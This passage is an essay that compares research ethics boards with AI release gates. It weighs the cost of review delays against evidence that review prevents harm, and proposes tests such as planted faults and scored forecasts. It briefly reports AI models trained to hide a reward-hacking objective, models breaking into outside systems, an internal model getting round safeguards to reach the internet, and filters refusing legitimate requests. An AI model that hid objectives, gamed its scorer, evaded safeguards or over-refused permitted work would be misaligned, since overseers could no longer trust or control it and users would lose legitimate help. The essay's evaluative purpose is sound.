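Hunter also objects that ISIS-2 was exceptional, because many trials find that a treatment doesn't work, and delaying those causes no deaths. This is mostly right, although a trial can also save lives by showing that a common treatment is harmful. The average number of deaths from delaying a trial is therefore much lower than for ISIS-2, but not zero. With Whitney and Schneider's inputs, each month of delay to ISIS-2 led to about 817 deaths. Suppose that one trial in 1,000 is as important and the rest save nobody. A month's delay then leads to an average of 0.8 deaths per trial, and a delay of 77 days, the average time for ethics review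 in New South Wales in 2012, leads to about two. If only one trial in 10,000 is that important, the 77-day delay leads to an average of 0.2 deaths. Nobody knows the right fraction, and a board can't tell beforehand which trial is the exception.

Hunter's main objection is that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so the total amount of research hardly falls and neither, presumably, does the number of lives it saves. This addresses how much research gets finished, but patients also care how soon. If every trial reported two months late, scientists could finish as many trials a year as before, but patients would still wait two months longer to benefit from each one.

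The objection does hold when the wait overlaps with other work. A cardiologist who submits her next protocol while finishing her current trial loses no time if the approval arrives before she is free to start. Whitney and Schneider complained that such overlap had become rare because US boards had begun to insist on finished protocols, down to the wording of newspaper advertisements. A board could recover some of the lost time by reviewing the risky parts of a study while the researcher is still working on the advertisements.

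Hunter's reply therefore shows that 6,538 is not a sound measure of the harm done by ethics review. He still accepts that procedural delays may lead to some deaths, and he wants regulators to remove any that don't improve decisions, such as repeated reviews by several committees.

### When consent uses up the treatment time

In emergency research, slow consent can harm participants. The CRASH-2 trial gave tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, or a placebo to 20,211 injured adults in 40 countries. According to *Tranexamic acid in pediatric trauma*, the drug saved about one life for every 67 people treated. It helped most when given within three hours of injury. Given later, it made no difference to overall mortality and may have increased deaths from bleeding.

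An hour spent finding a relative and explaining a form can push a patient past the three-hour limit. At least one more patient would probably die for every 67 who missed the limit but would otherwise have received the drug in time. In a trial that gives half its patients a placebo, that means one extra death for every 134 patients delayed this long. Ian Roberts, one of the trial's leaders, and his colleagues argued in 2011 that such consent rituals can kill, and can also hide a treatment's benefit by diluting it.

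Regulators can make an exception here without abandoning consent. *Effects of tranexamic acid on death, disability, vascular occlusive events*, the report of the follow-up trial CRASH-3, notes that most people with a traumatic brain injury cannot consent. It adds that the Declaration of Helsinki, an international statement of research ethics, makes an exception for them.

### Staff hours and approval times

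Delays to less dramatic research are easier to measure. When Christopher Robertson, a law professor, moved to the University of Arizona, he learned that telling participants how much he proposed to pay them counted as "undue influence", though his previous board had approved similar practices for years. To show how widely boards differ, he cites a 2006 article by Green and colleagues, who sought approval for one observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres.

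Green's team spent about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months on ethics review. That is roughly two and a half years of full-time work, or 109 hours per centre. Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers had designed the study to qualify for expedited review, but only 10 centres expedited it, while 31 sent it to the full board, one exempted it and one rejected it as too risky. Most of the resubmissions concerned the wording of the consent form. Two boards insisted on changes that, in the researchers' view, increased the risk to participants, so *a* may have been negative for those centres.

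Boards may not be responsible for all of the 286 days. *Recruitment activities for a nationwide, population-based, group-randomized trial* describes a later Veterans Affairs trial with 48 facilities, where the median time to approval fell from 255 days to 94 after the organisers hired someone with experience of ethics boards. Separate research committees had taken most of the time, and the ethics board usually needed only another two to four weeks. Patel, Stevens and Puga (2013), in *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval*, found a similar pattern across 14 boards. Local investigators took an average of 45 days to submit the study, and the boards approved it in 14. But the review process may still have caused some of the 45-day delay, because Patel and colleagues suspect that unclear definitions and conflicting readings of the rules slowed the investigators down.

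Turnaround time alone understates how much a review gate delays a project. The gate's designer should record when the project was otherwise ready, when the application arrived, each time it changed hands, and when work began. These dates would show whether to hire another reviewer, rewrite the instructions or abolish a committee.

The dates still leave out research that people give up on. The surgeon who had to read six pages aloud about a sliver of skin never enrolled patients in research again. Large companies can spread the cost of a compliance office over many trials. Whitney told Astral Codex Ten about a friend at a big gene therapy enterprise who didn't consider boards a problem at all. Whitney worries more about small, unfunded projects by people starting out. For them, a fixed requirement of 109 hours can be more work than the study itself.

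### What AI gates cost

Safety gates take up AI developers' staff time and computing power, and they delay products. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has postponed the main training run of its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which has delayed some launches. Dozens of technical staff had already moved from improving models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including some of the most senior, are now joining them. These delays and staff moves matter for a company whose US rivals, by Amodei's account, are rarely more than a few months ahead or behind.

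Filters can also refuse legitimate requests, and they take computing power to run. When Anthropic's researchers tested an early set in 2025, the model refused 0.38 percentage points more of its ordinary traffic, a difference small enough to be chance, and used 23.7 per cent more computing power to answer. A real increase of that size would mean 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. Most would be a slight inconvenience, but a few might stop a biologist from checking a vaccine experiment. An average refusal rate doesn't distinguish between the two, so developers should measure refusals separately among the biologists and security staff who are most likely to ask alarming questions for good reasons.

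The loss of defensive use is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, they got a head start on fixing their software, and attackers couldn't use the model. But a hospital or small company outside the group couldn't use it to look for flaws in its own software either. The restriction helped such a hospital only if attackers would have gained more from the model than its own staff would have. In June, the government's order kept both attackers and defenders from using Fable 5 for more than two weeks.

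A delay can also be useful. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the postponed training run helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number alone is weak evidence about *a*, because one flaw that let a thief copy a model would matter more than thousands of minor ones.

### The wait of 60 to 90 days

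To slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build their successors, which then help build theirs, Amodei has proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is allowed to help build the next one. A government agency could extend the wait. The proposal is a good case for the formula because the length of the wait is known and almost everything else is uncertain. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times attributes the gap between 14 and 60 days to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors.

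Amodei (2026) recognizes that going slower has drawbacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, he predicted that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalled that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the wait he proposes would do less harm than a ban on release for the same period, because customers could still use a new model, including for medical research. Only its use in building better AI would have to stop. The main drawback is that later models would be delayed.

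How much a waiting period would delay AI progress depends on a forecast. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) by about four months, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is limited because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, expects a wait of 60 to 90 days to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

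The two estimates aren't independent. Both come from models built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for, so they could share a mistake. Both are also far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei says could greatly reduce the risk.

The benefits and costs can go into one unit, years of the good that advanced AI might do. The wait is worth it if

*p* × *a* − *r* > *d*/*T*

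where *p* is the probability of a catastrophe without the wait and *a* is the share of that probability the wait removes. *r* is any extra probability of catastrophe because less careful rivals gain ground. *d* is how long the wait postpones the benefits, and *T* is how many years of benefits a catastrophe would destroy. With Gould and Bostock's 126 days for *d* and, as an arbitrary choice, 50 years for *T*, the right-hand side is about 0.7 per cent.

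| Risk without the wait | Share the wait removes | Risk added by rivals | Net reduction in risk | Worth it if *T* is 50 years? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 0 | 1 point | Yes |
| 5% | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | No |
| 5% | 5% | 0 | 0.25 points | No |
| 20% | 5% | 0 | 1 point | Yes |

Every percentage in the table is invented, and reasonable people could defend any row. If *T* is set at 500 years to include what future generations would lose in a catastrophe, the right-hand side falls to 0.07 per cent and all four rows pass. The weight people give to the distant future can therefore matter more than anything a tester could measure. But if rivals add more risk than the wait removes, waiting does harm however long *T* is.

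The averted share depends on what happens during the wait. If the developer does nothing with the 60 days, the wait only gives governments and safety researchers some time. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes using the time for tests. The developer would send an auditor a digital fingerprint of each version of a new model, and for a set number of days could use that version only for safety testing. The minimum might start at 10 days and rise to 90. The auditor could allow early use in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

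That proposal would let the developer keep training the model. annawang worries that a ban on training would encourage developers to hand over fewer versions for testing. The concern is sensible, but it doesn't settle what happens if the tests go badly. If the model enters use on day 61 regardless of the results, the wait delays it as a gate would, without giving anyone the power to refuse it. Legislators could avoid this by letting the agency extend the wait for a particular model when a test gives a result that has been agreed to count as bad.

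Lifland estimates from his model that Anthropic's six-week postponement of a training run will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Nearly all the postponement's value must then come from the work Anthropic does in those weeks.

### Rivals and the price of waiting

The risk added by rivals depends on who has to wait. If Anthropic waits alone, its American competitors can use the time to catch up. If a law makes all of them wait, only foreign developers gain. If the leading country is six months ahead, a delay of 126 days would use up about two thirds of its lead, and a delay of 37 days would use up a fifth.

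Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He would slow down at home, keep restricting exports and seek some coordination with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so the US could not wait long enough on its own. He would pause research as soon as possible to show China that the US is serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as the US could without losing to China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, would stop altogether and considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

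They disagree about *p*, *a* and *r* more than about the arithmetic. Someone who thinks safety research needs a decade will put the averted share for a four-month delay close to zero, but can still support the wait as practice for a longer one. Someone who thinks China will race regardless of what the US does will put *r* higher than someone who expects China to reciprocate. Any agency that sets the length of the wait should publish its figures for all three, even if they are guesses, and say what evidence would change them.

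### Error budgets

Google engineers use an error budget to keep caution from growing unchecked, a reader told Astral Codex Ten. A committee of managers decides how often a service may fail. At 99.9 per cent availability, for example, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. When failures use up the budget, the engineers slow down their releases and work on reliability. Hardly ever failing also counts as a fault, because the team is probably being too careful and should release changes faster.

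The method works because a website fails often enough for engineers to measure the rate, each failure is fairly small, and the service can be restored. Much of the work of ethics boards has similar features. A university could decide how many minor complaints, such as a participant finding a question upsetting, it would accept per 1,000 survey studies. If complaints exceeded that number, the board would look more closely at surveys. If there were almost none for two years, the board would have to move some surveys to a lighter level of review or explain why not. Participants would need an easy way to complain, since otherwise the board could mistake unreported problems for an absence of problems. An AI developer could set a similar limit on how much minor misuse its filters let through, and loosen the filters when they caught almost nothing but harmless requests.

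Such a budget has moral limits even for recoverable harms. A website's owner may accept 43 minutes of failure on behalf of customers who can go elsewhere, but a board should not aim for a quota of injured volunteers. The budget should cover harms that participants knew about and accepted, and nobody should treat the unused part as permission to cause more.

The method does not work for catastrophes, because a developer is likely to see none in 50 releases even if each carries a 1 per cent risk. If the developer had decided to accept a risk of only 1 in 1,000, a team following the error-budget rule would probably conclude from those 50 releases that it was being too careful. It would then take more risk when it was already taking ten times the accepted amount, and a single failure could exceed any budget.

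A developer can still set a budget for precursors, such as dangerous actions that a monitor misses, but it should use the budget only to decide when there are too many and it should stop. If the count is too low, the developer has reason to plant some known examples and check whether the monitor still catches them.

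## Testing whether the gate reduces harm

A developer can check a single monitor by planting known examples. Checking a whole gate is harder because it requires estimating how much of the expected harm the review prevents. Nobody has a sound estimate of this for ethics boards, even though they have reviewed research for half a century.

### What researchers have measured

In 2011 Lura Abbott and Christine Grady reviewed 43 studies of US ethics boards. They found much evidence that boards differ in their decisions, speed and reading of the rules, but no study that evaluated how well boards protect people. Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues (2015), in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness*, searched more widely and found 198 studies, published between 1979 and 2014. None was a controlled trial of ethics review. About three quarters examined administrative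 processes, half reported the views of board members, and only seven studied the people who take part in research.

Sixteen of the papers discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none gave a working definition of either. Only two followed boards over time. In one, researchers traced the projects that a British committee approved between 1970 and 1978, and found that investigators had completed 43 per cent and abandoned 20 per cent. The abandonment rate matters because an abandoned study may have exposed people to risk for nothing, but it doesn't show whether the committee made anyone safer.

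The burdens of review have attracted much more attention. *Burdens on research imposed by institutional review boards* (Silberman and Kahn, 2011) drew on 52 studies. The University of Pennsylvania, home to a consortium that is trying to evaluate ethics oversight, says one reason for the imbalance is that it is easier to document a harm that occurred than one that a board prevented. As a result, critics of boards can usually cite figures and their defenders usually can't, but this doesn't show which side is right.

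Official checks on boards have a similar gap. Auditors and accreditation bodies examine a board's membership, procedures and records. According to Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, such checks can make boards more consistent, but they show only that a board carried out its assigned tasks. Coleman and Bouësseau would ask whether review

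- improves participants' understanding of a study
- affects their decision to join
- changes their experience of research or their attitude to it
- makes research less risky
- makes research more responsive to what the local community needs
- produces advice that researchers actually follow.

The last of these is probably the easiest to check, because an auditor can compare the board's letter with what the researchers did. Participants' understanding is not much harder to check. In a low-risk study, half the participants could read the researcher's original consent form and the other half the board's edited version, and then both groups could answer the same ten questions. Riskiness is the hardest to check. Injuries may rise after a country sets up its first committee simply because researchers have started to study more serious illnesses.

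Some measures of review quality test only a board's documents. In *Flying Blind*, Shum, Hey and colleagues (2024) searched the guidance of 35 US institutions for terms related to scientific quality. Scientific quality matters because a badly designed trial puts people at risk without producing useful knowledge. Terms related to reducing bias appeared at least once in 53 per cent of the sets of guidance, and terms related to confounding factors in 10 per cent. The missing terms are a bad sign, but a board could quickly improve its score by adding them, without changing how it reviews research.

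Rosenfeld (2020) argues in *Institutional Review Board Assessment* that reduced harm is the wrong standard. Boards judge whether a study is ethically acceptable, and harm happens later, in encounters between investigators and participants that the board never sees. A comparison group that faced the risks of research without any review would also be very hard to create. Even if one board stopped reviewing, researchers would keep designing studies the way they learned to under the wider system, so the comparison would understate what review achieves.

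These are good reasons not to judge a board by its injury rate alone. But the regulations require boards to find that risks are "minimized", so it is fair to ask whether they are. A test that compares two kinds of review doesn't need a group without review.

### One protocol and twelve committees

The easiest comparison is to send the same study to several boards. Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) did this in *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, with the help of the Health Research Authority, which runs England's committees. Their trial was for premature babies who need blood transfusions. Some British doctors stop milk feeds during a transfusion and others continue them, and nobody knows which is safer. The researchers wanted to assign babies to either practice at random, and to enrol every eligible baby unless the parents opted out.

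Twelve committees received the same application without knowing that others had it. Nine approved it, most of them after correspondence, and three rejected it because they considered the opt-out consent invalid. Two committees chosen at random from the twelve would therefore disagree about 41 per cent of the time. This result may not be typical, because only 27 of the 88 committees that the Authority approached had agreed to take part in such an exercise, and the researchers deliberately chose a contentious form of consent.

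Committees differ even more in what they notice. The Authority also runs exercises in which committees knowingly review the same real application, and Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes of two of them. In one, fifteen committees reviewed a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for recurrent urinary infections. They raised 130 different points, only eight of which came up in more than half the committees. Nine committees gave provisional opinions and six gave unfavourable ones, and the minutes didn't make clear why. These verdicts probably exaggerate the disagreement, because the committees couldn't question the researchers, who might have settled some of the concerns.

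Trace and Kolstoe calculated the share of each committee's points that most of the other committees also raised. The average was 23 per cent for the herbal trial, 35 per cent for a study of sleeping boxes for babies, and 32 per cent for the transfusion trial. Committees evidently spend much of a meeting on matters that similar committees don't consider worth mentioning. But a low score doesn't always mean that a committee did badly, because spotting a dangerous drug interaction that fourteen others missed would also lower its score.

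Disagreement shows that the result depends partly on which committee reviews the application, so applicants have something to gain by shopping around. If there is a right answer about opt-out consent, at least three of the twelve committees got it wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which ones. Agreement would show even less about safety, since twelve committees that approved everything would also agree. Rosenfeld suggests that boards monitor their own consistency and explain any departures from it, because two studies that look alike may differ in a fact that matters.

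### A fake device with a known answer

To find out who is right, testers need a case where they already know the answer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) created one by inventing a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. GAO investigators sent the plan to three independent boards, and Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

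One board unanimously approved the plan after minor edits, and its minutes described the plan as "probably very safe". The investigators had told this board that the FDA had already cleared the device, which the board could have disproved by searching the agency's online database. The other two boards asked for so much detail that the investigators gave up. A member of one of them called the plan the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The board that approved the plan later stopped reviewing new FDA-regulated studies and eventually closed.

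The investigators also created a fictitious review board, advertised "Fast Approval!" and registered it with HHS. A real company sent the fake board an application to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery.

This was a much better test than comparing minutes, but it covered only three boards. One failure in three is consistent with a true failure rate between 1 and 91 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. The investigators also picked boards that asked for relatively little paperwork at the start, so these boards may have been worse than average. They sent no harmless study for comparison, so a board that rejected every application would have passed.

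### What federal inspectors check

GAO returned to the subject in 2023 and counted about 2,300 US boards overseen by the FDA and OHRP. The FDA had averaged 133 inspections a year since 2010. OHRP aimed for three or four routine inspections a year but completed one in each of the two years before the COVID-19 pandemic. At four a year, it would need about 400 years to visit the more than 1,600 organisations whose boards review HHS-supported research.

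OHRP officials said their recent routine inspections had found no major systemic problems, but they made so few visits that this is weak reassurance. Even ten clean inspections in a row would be compatible with serious problems at about a quarter of all boards, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

The agencies also had poor information for choosing whom to inspect. One organisation with eight boards reported their combined total of studies for each board, so it appeared to review eight times as many studies as it did. The FDA's later review of its own programme found that independent boards handled about half of the clinical research the agency regulates but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it selected for inspection. The FDA now plans to visit the busy ones at least every five years.

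More inspections would reveal more about compliance, but neither agency had ever assessed whether boards protect participants. Federal watchdogs and commissions had been recommending since 1998 that someone find a way to do this. When HHS revised the Common Rule, officials discussed a central database of adverse events, which might have let them compare boards. They dropped the idea after many commenters doubted that the figures would be valid. GAO recommended that the agencies bring experts together, examine possible measures and adopt them "as appropriate". It suggested peer audits, mock protocols and surveys of participants.

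HHS agreed and held the meetings. Its advisory committee on research protection, SACHRP (2023), recommended relying in the short term on inspections, accreditation and training, while admitting that these are "proxies for quality and effectiveness". It also asked for grants to find better measures. A panel of experts discussed four approaches in October 2024. GAO then marked the recommendation as closed and implemented, and openly reported that HHS had adopted no new measure. It could do so because the recommendation included the words "as appropriate". Officials completed the recommended step but still don't know whether the boards work. GAO's other three recommendations, on inspections and data, were still open in December 2025.

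### Klote's plan for randomised trials

Molly Klote, who ran OHRP for six months in 2025, thought that several requirements in the latest revision of the Common Rule rested on expert opinion. These included the rule that consent forms present "key information" and the rule that a single board review each multisite study. She told Defino (2025), in *Klote’s Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to ‘Fix’ OHRP, the Common Rule*, that nobody had gathered evidence on whether these requirements did any good.

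Federal agencies can waive parts of the Common Rule, and Klote wanted to test waiving some of them in randomised trials. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had verbally agreed to pay for a coordinator for five years to organise experiments with partners such as VA and military hospitals. The written agreement was awaiting signatures when the government dismissed Klote in July 2025, in a wider round of job cuts. She didn't know what had happened to the agreement, and doubted that OHRP had enough staff left to take on anything new.

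Klote also suspected that one of the lighter forms of review wasn't working, but would not change it without data because any change by OHRP has large effects on the institutions that have to follow it. Waiting for data is sensible for someone who can run the trials, but once the trials are gone, it leaves every existing requirement in place, including the useless ones.

Such trials could measure understanding or delay with a few hundred people or studies. Serious harm would take far more. Suppose that it affects one participant in 600, as in Pfizer's phase 1 trials, and that a new kind of review halves the rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, each group needs about

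*n* = 2.8² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

participants, where *p*₁ is 1/600 and *p*₂ is 1/1,200. That comes to about 28,000 people in each group. The real number would be higher, because a board approves whole studies and people in the same study tend to share its dangers. But more than 100,000 healthy people join phase 1 trials every year, so a national agency could do it. The lack of evidence about ethics boards is therefore not simply a consequence of harm being rare.

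### The surgical checklist

Surgeons have tested a safety procedure on this scale. The World Health Organization's 19-item checklist is meant to improve communication and consistency in the operating theatre. Researchers introduced it in eight hospitals around the world and compared patients before and after. The results, published in 2009, were so striking that many countries adopted the checklist. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) then studied its adoption across a whole province in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. The 2009 figures below come from Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*.

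| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | 101 Ontario hospitals, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% |
| Complications before and after | 11% and 7% | 3.86% and 3.82% |
| Setting | Hospitals taking part in a study | Hospitals following a province-wide policy |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from a reduction of about a fifth in the odds of death to a slight increase, so the checklist may have saved some lives. But the study was large enough to rule out anything like the halving seen in 2009. Ontario's hospitals performed more than 109,000 operations in the three months before they adopted the checklist, and over 700 of the patients died.

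One possible explanation is that staff ticked the boxes without doing the checks. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports that Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought it unlikely that hospitals reporting 100 per cent compliance had really achieved it. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, which was based on watching operations, also found that teams fell short, some specialties more than others. Another possible explanation is that three months was too little time for surgical teams to change how they work together, a change that some people think mattered more in 2009 than the list itself.

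Ontario may also have had less room for improvement, although the two baselines aren't strictly comparable because its researchers took complications from administrative records, which can miss some. Alternatively, the first study may have exaggerated the effect, since it had no comparison group and staff who volunteer for a safety study may improve for other reasons.

Scotland's experience suggests that a national surgical checklist programme can reduce deaths. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports a 36.6 per cent relative fall in deaths among surgical patients there, with no similar improvement among other patients. But Scotland introduced the checklist as part of a wider safety programme, so nobody can tell how much of the fall was due to the checklist. González Mariño (2024), in *Safety of surgery*, assessed three analyses that pooled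 checklist studies. All three linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications, but most of the underlying studies were observational, and González Mariño rated confidence in the results as critically low.

Surgeons still disagree about the checklist, but their disagreement is about its measured effect on deaths. The Ontario result also shows why a successful pilot isn't enough. A gate that works among enthusiasts can become paperwork once it is compulsory, and the only way to notice is to keep measuring the outcome and observing whether people really do the checks.

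### Five tests for an AI gate

Nobody could test an AI release gate by counting catastrophes. If review halved a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe per release, a trial would need about 4,700 releases in each group to detect the effect, and about 70 catastrophes would occur during the trial. Researchers can therefore test only parts of the gate.

| Test | What testers do | What it can reveal about rare harms |
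|---|---|---|
| Duplicate blind review | Give two teams the same evidence and keep them apart | Whether the standard is clear, but not whether either team is right |
| Planted faults | Hide known dangers among harmless cases | How often reviewers catch a danger of a kind that testers can imitate |
| Scored forecasts | Record reviewers' predictions and check them later | Whether reviewers understand precursors |
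| Comparison with later incidents | Match findings before release with what went wrong afterwards | Which kinds of warning the tests miss |
| Public log | Publish each refusal and change | Whether the gate has any force |

METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports are the closest thing to a duplicate review of an AI release, but METR knew the company's conclusion from the start. A developer could instead give the evidence, without its own conclusion, to two teams that don't confer. Both teams should be able to question the developer, because the British exercises suggest that some disagreements disappear once reviewers get answers.

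A high rate of agreement can be misleading. If each team independently passes 95 per cent of models at random, the two will agree about 90 per cent of the time. So the organiser should choose difficult cases, including past models close to a threshold, and compare the teams' reasons as well as their verdicts.

In 2025 a group led by Anthropic planted a fault in an AI model by training it to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. The group then asked four teams to investigate the model. Three teams had access to its internal workings and training data, and they discovered the objective within three days. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and did not discover it. The result suggests that good access can help reviewers find hidden faults, but these teams had reason to be suspicious because they knew they were in an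 exercise, and reviewers of a routine release may have no such reason.

Planting faults is the most useful of the five tests for rare harms because it measures the two rates needed for Bayes' rule, which are how often reviewers flag dangerous models and how often they flag safe ones. The organiser has to include harmless models to get the second rate, which GAO's investigators could not measure. If reviewers flagged six out of ten dangerous models and two out of ten safe ones, the difference could easily be luck. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between rates of 60 and 20 per cent, the organiser needs about 23 models of each kind.

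Training so many dangerous models would be expensive, and after the break-ins of 2026 we can't assume that a test environment will contain them. A cheaper method is to plant a fault in the paperwork. The organiser could include results from the wrong version of a model, or a claim that a filter was running when the logs show that it was off. Reviewers who check the logs will find the fault. The board that believed the false claim of FDA clearance failed a test of this kind.

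Planted faults are limited to those someone has thought of. A model that learned during ordinary training to hide its intentions may behave quite differently from one that researchers trained to hide them. A good detection rate is therefore evidence only that the gate catches dangers similar to the planted ones.

There is no well-known example of a release gate or ethics board scoring its members' forecasts, though the method is simple. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always forecasts 50 per cent scores 0.25.

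To test the review itself, each reviewer should forecast, before and after reading the evidence, whether outsiders will find a universal jailbreak for a model within 60 days of release. Suppose they find one for 8 of 20 models. A reviewer who first gave every model a 40 per cent chance gets a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. After reading the evidence, the reviewer raises ten of the forecasts to 70 per cent and lowers the other ten to 10 per cent. If seven of the first ten models and one of the second ten are jailbroken, the score improves to 0.15. If the second score is no better than the first over many releases, the evidence isn't helping the reviewers predict jailbreaks.

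Forecasts of catastrophes can't help test whether the gate reduces harm. After 50 releases without a catastrophe, reviewers who had put the risk per release at 1 in 100 and at 1 in 1,000 would both have nearly perfect accuracy scores.

After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic compared its earlier tests with the later incidents and found that the tests had given no warning of misbehaviour that serious. The result was valuable, but Anthropic made the comparison only after a scandal. A routine comparison would cover every release, perhaps after six months, and include models that had caused no trouble, so that reviewers could see how often the tests had raised false alarms.

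A successful warning can look like a false alarm, because the developer fixes the problem and no incident follows. The record therefore has to include what the developer did about each warning. The most informative cases are models that the developer released after overruling a warning. If these models cause incidents more often than models that drew no warning, the reviewers are detecting real risks. If they don't, the reviewers may be worrying about the wrong things, or the incidents may have gone undetected.

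Neither field has a full public log of what applicants proposed, what reviewers objected to and what went ahead. Applicants could game such a log by adding something outrageous to a proposal and later dropping it, and a long list of changes wouldn't show that any of them helped.

To test whether review makes proposals safer, an independent panel could compare the original and revised versions of a sample of proposals, without being told which was which, and judge which was safer. If the panel preferred the original about half the time, the reviewers would be changing proposals without making them safer. For an AI release, the two versions might be the safeguards the developer first planned and the ones it launched with, and the panel could try to defeat both. Ethics boards could start with past cases, because their files already contain both versions of thousands of studies.

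## Revising and removing requirements

If such a panel found that a routine change made studies no safer, the board could stop asking for it. Boards and regulators seldom take that step. In 1998 the HHS Inspector General suggested ending the full annual review of every study, and the government took 20 years to end it for most low-risk research.

### Why requirements are easier to add than to remove

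An official who relaxes a safety rule takes a personal risk. Roots of Progress quotes a former FDA regulator whose team was ready to approve genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign because he worried about how bad a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

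Some volunteers are usually harmed, whatever the rules. Research seriously harmed about one in 600 volunteers in Pfizer's phase 1 trials. At that rate, it would seriously harm about 170 of the 100,000 healthy people who join such trials in a year. If a regulator cuts a useless page from the consent form, critics can blame the next injury on the missing page, and the regulator will struggle to prove them wrong. If the regulator keeps the page, hardly anyone notices the wasted time. At three minutes each, 100,000 volunteers spend 5,000 hours reading it, more than two and a half years of full-time work, but no single volunteer loses enough time to complain.

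A company with a voluntary gate is under the opposite pressure, because it pays for its own safeguards, loses sales while it waits, and mostly protects strangers. Amodei accepts that competition drives a race to the bottom but thinks a "Race to the Top" can counteract it. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take much more interest in the practice, though this is his own account of his company's recruiting. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though recruits could see that practice too.

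Still, companies sometimes slow down despite competition. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round safeguards to reach the internet. Anthropic postponed its own training run in November without such an incident (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Both companies acknowledge that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic could afford to wait because it had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days before the postponement (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), but it now has many more shareholders, who may oppose delays.

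### The Common Rule revision

The largest attempt to lighten US ethics review took seven and a half years. HHS asked for comments on changing the Common Rule in July 2011, published a detailed proposal in September 2015 and issued the final rule in January 2017. It then postponed the main compliance date twice, from January 2018 to January 2019.

During the last six months of that delay, institutions could adopt three burden-reducing provisions early. These removed some activities, such as oral history and journalism, from the definition of research, ended annual review for certain low-risk studies, and dropped the requirement that boards review grant applications.

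The revision also created new exemptions. One covers harmless behavioural experiments on adults who agree in advance. Another covers the reuse of identifiable data or tissue samples when people have given broad consent to future research, though a board must still do a limited check. A third, described by the Congressional Research Service, exempts research on existing health records that the federal medical privacy rule already covers. Removing a requirement is easiest to defend in cases like the third, where another safeguard remains in place.

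But the same revision added requirements. Consent forms must now open with a concise summary of key information. If researchers collect identifiable samples or data, the form must state whether they may reuse that material after removing names. Where relevant, it must mention commercial profit and whole-genome sequencing. Each addition tells participants something they might want to know, but a longer form can also leave them understanding less. Molly Klote planned trials that might have shown whether the key-information rule helps, but she lost her job before they could start.

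### Whether one board saves time

Since January 2020 the revised rule has required most federally funded studies at several US sites to use a single board. There is no good estimate of how much time this has saved nationally. In the flu vaccine trial in heart patients, which gives the clearest comparison, approval came about 40 days faster at sites that accepted the central board. Those sites may have been quicker for other reasons.

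The requirement has been awkward to implement. OHRP issued a set of exceptions in November 2019, two months before the requirement began, and another in October 2020. Each institution also has to agree to rely on an outside board. A national agreement called SMART IRB exists for this purpose, and in 2026 the National Institutes of Health still planned to improve it and expand its use.

A single board can slow the start of a study. In Green's study at 43 veterans' medical centres, approvals from separate boards took between 52 and 798 days. With one board of median speed, every centre would have waited 286 days. The rule therefore helps most when a study needs all its sites, and its success depends heavily on which board is chosen.

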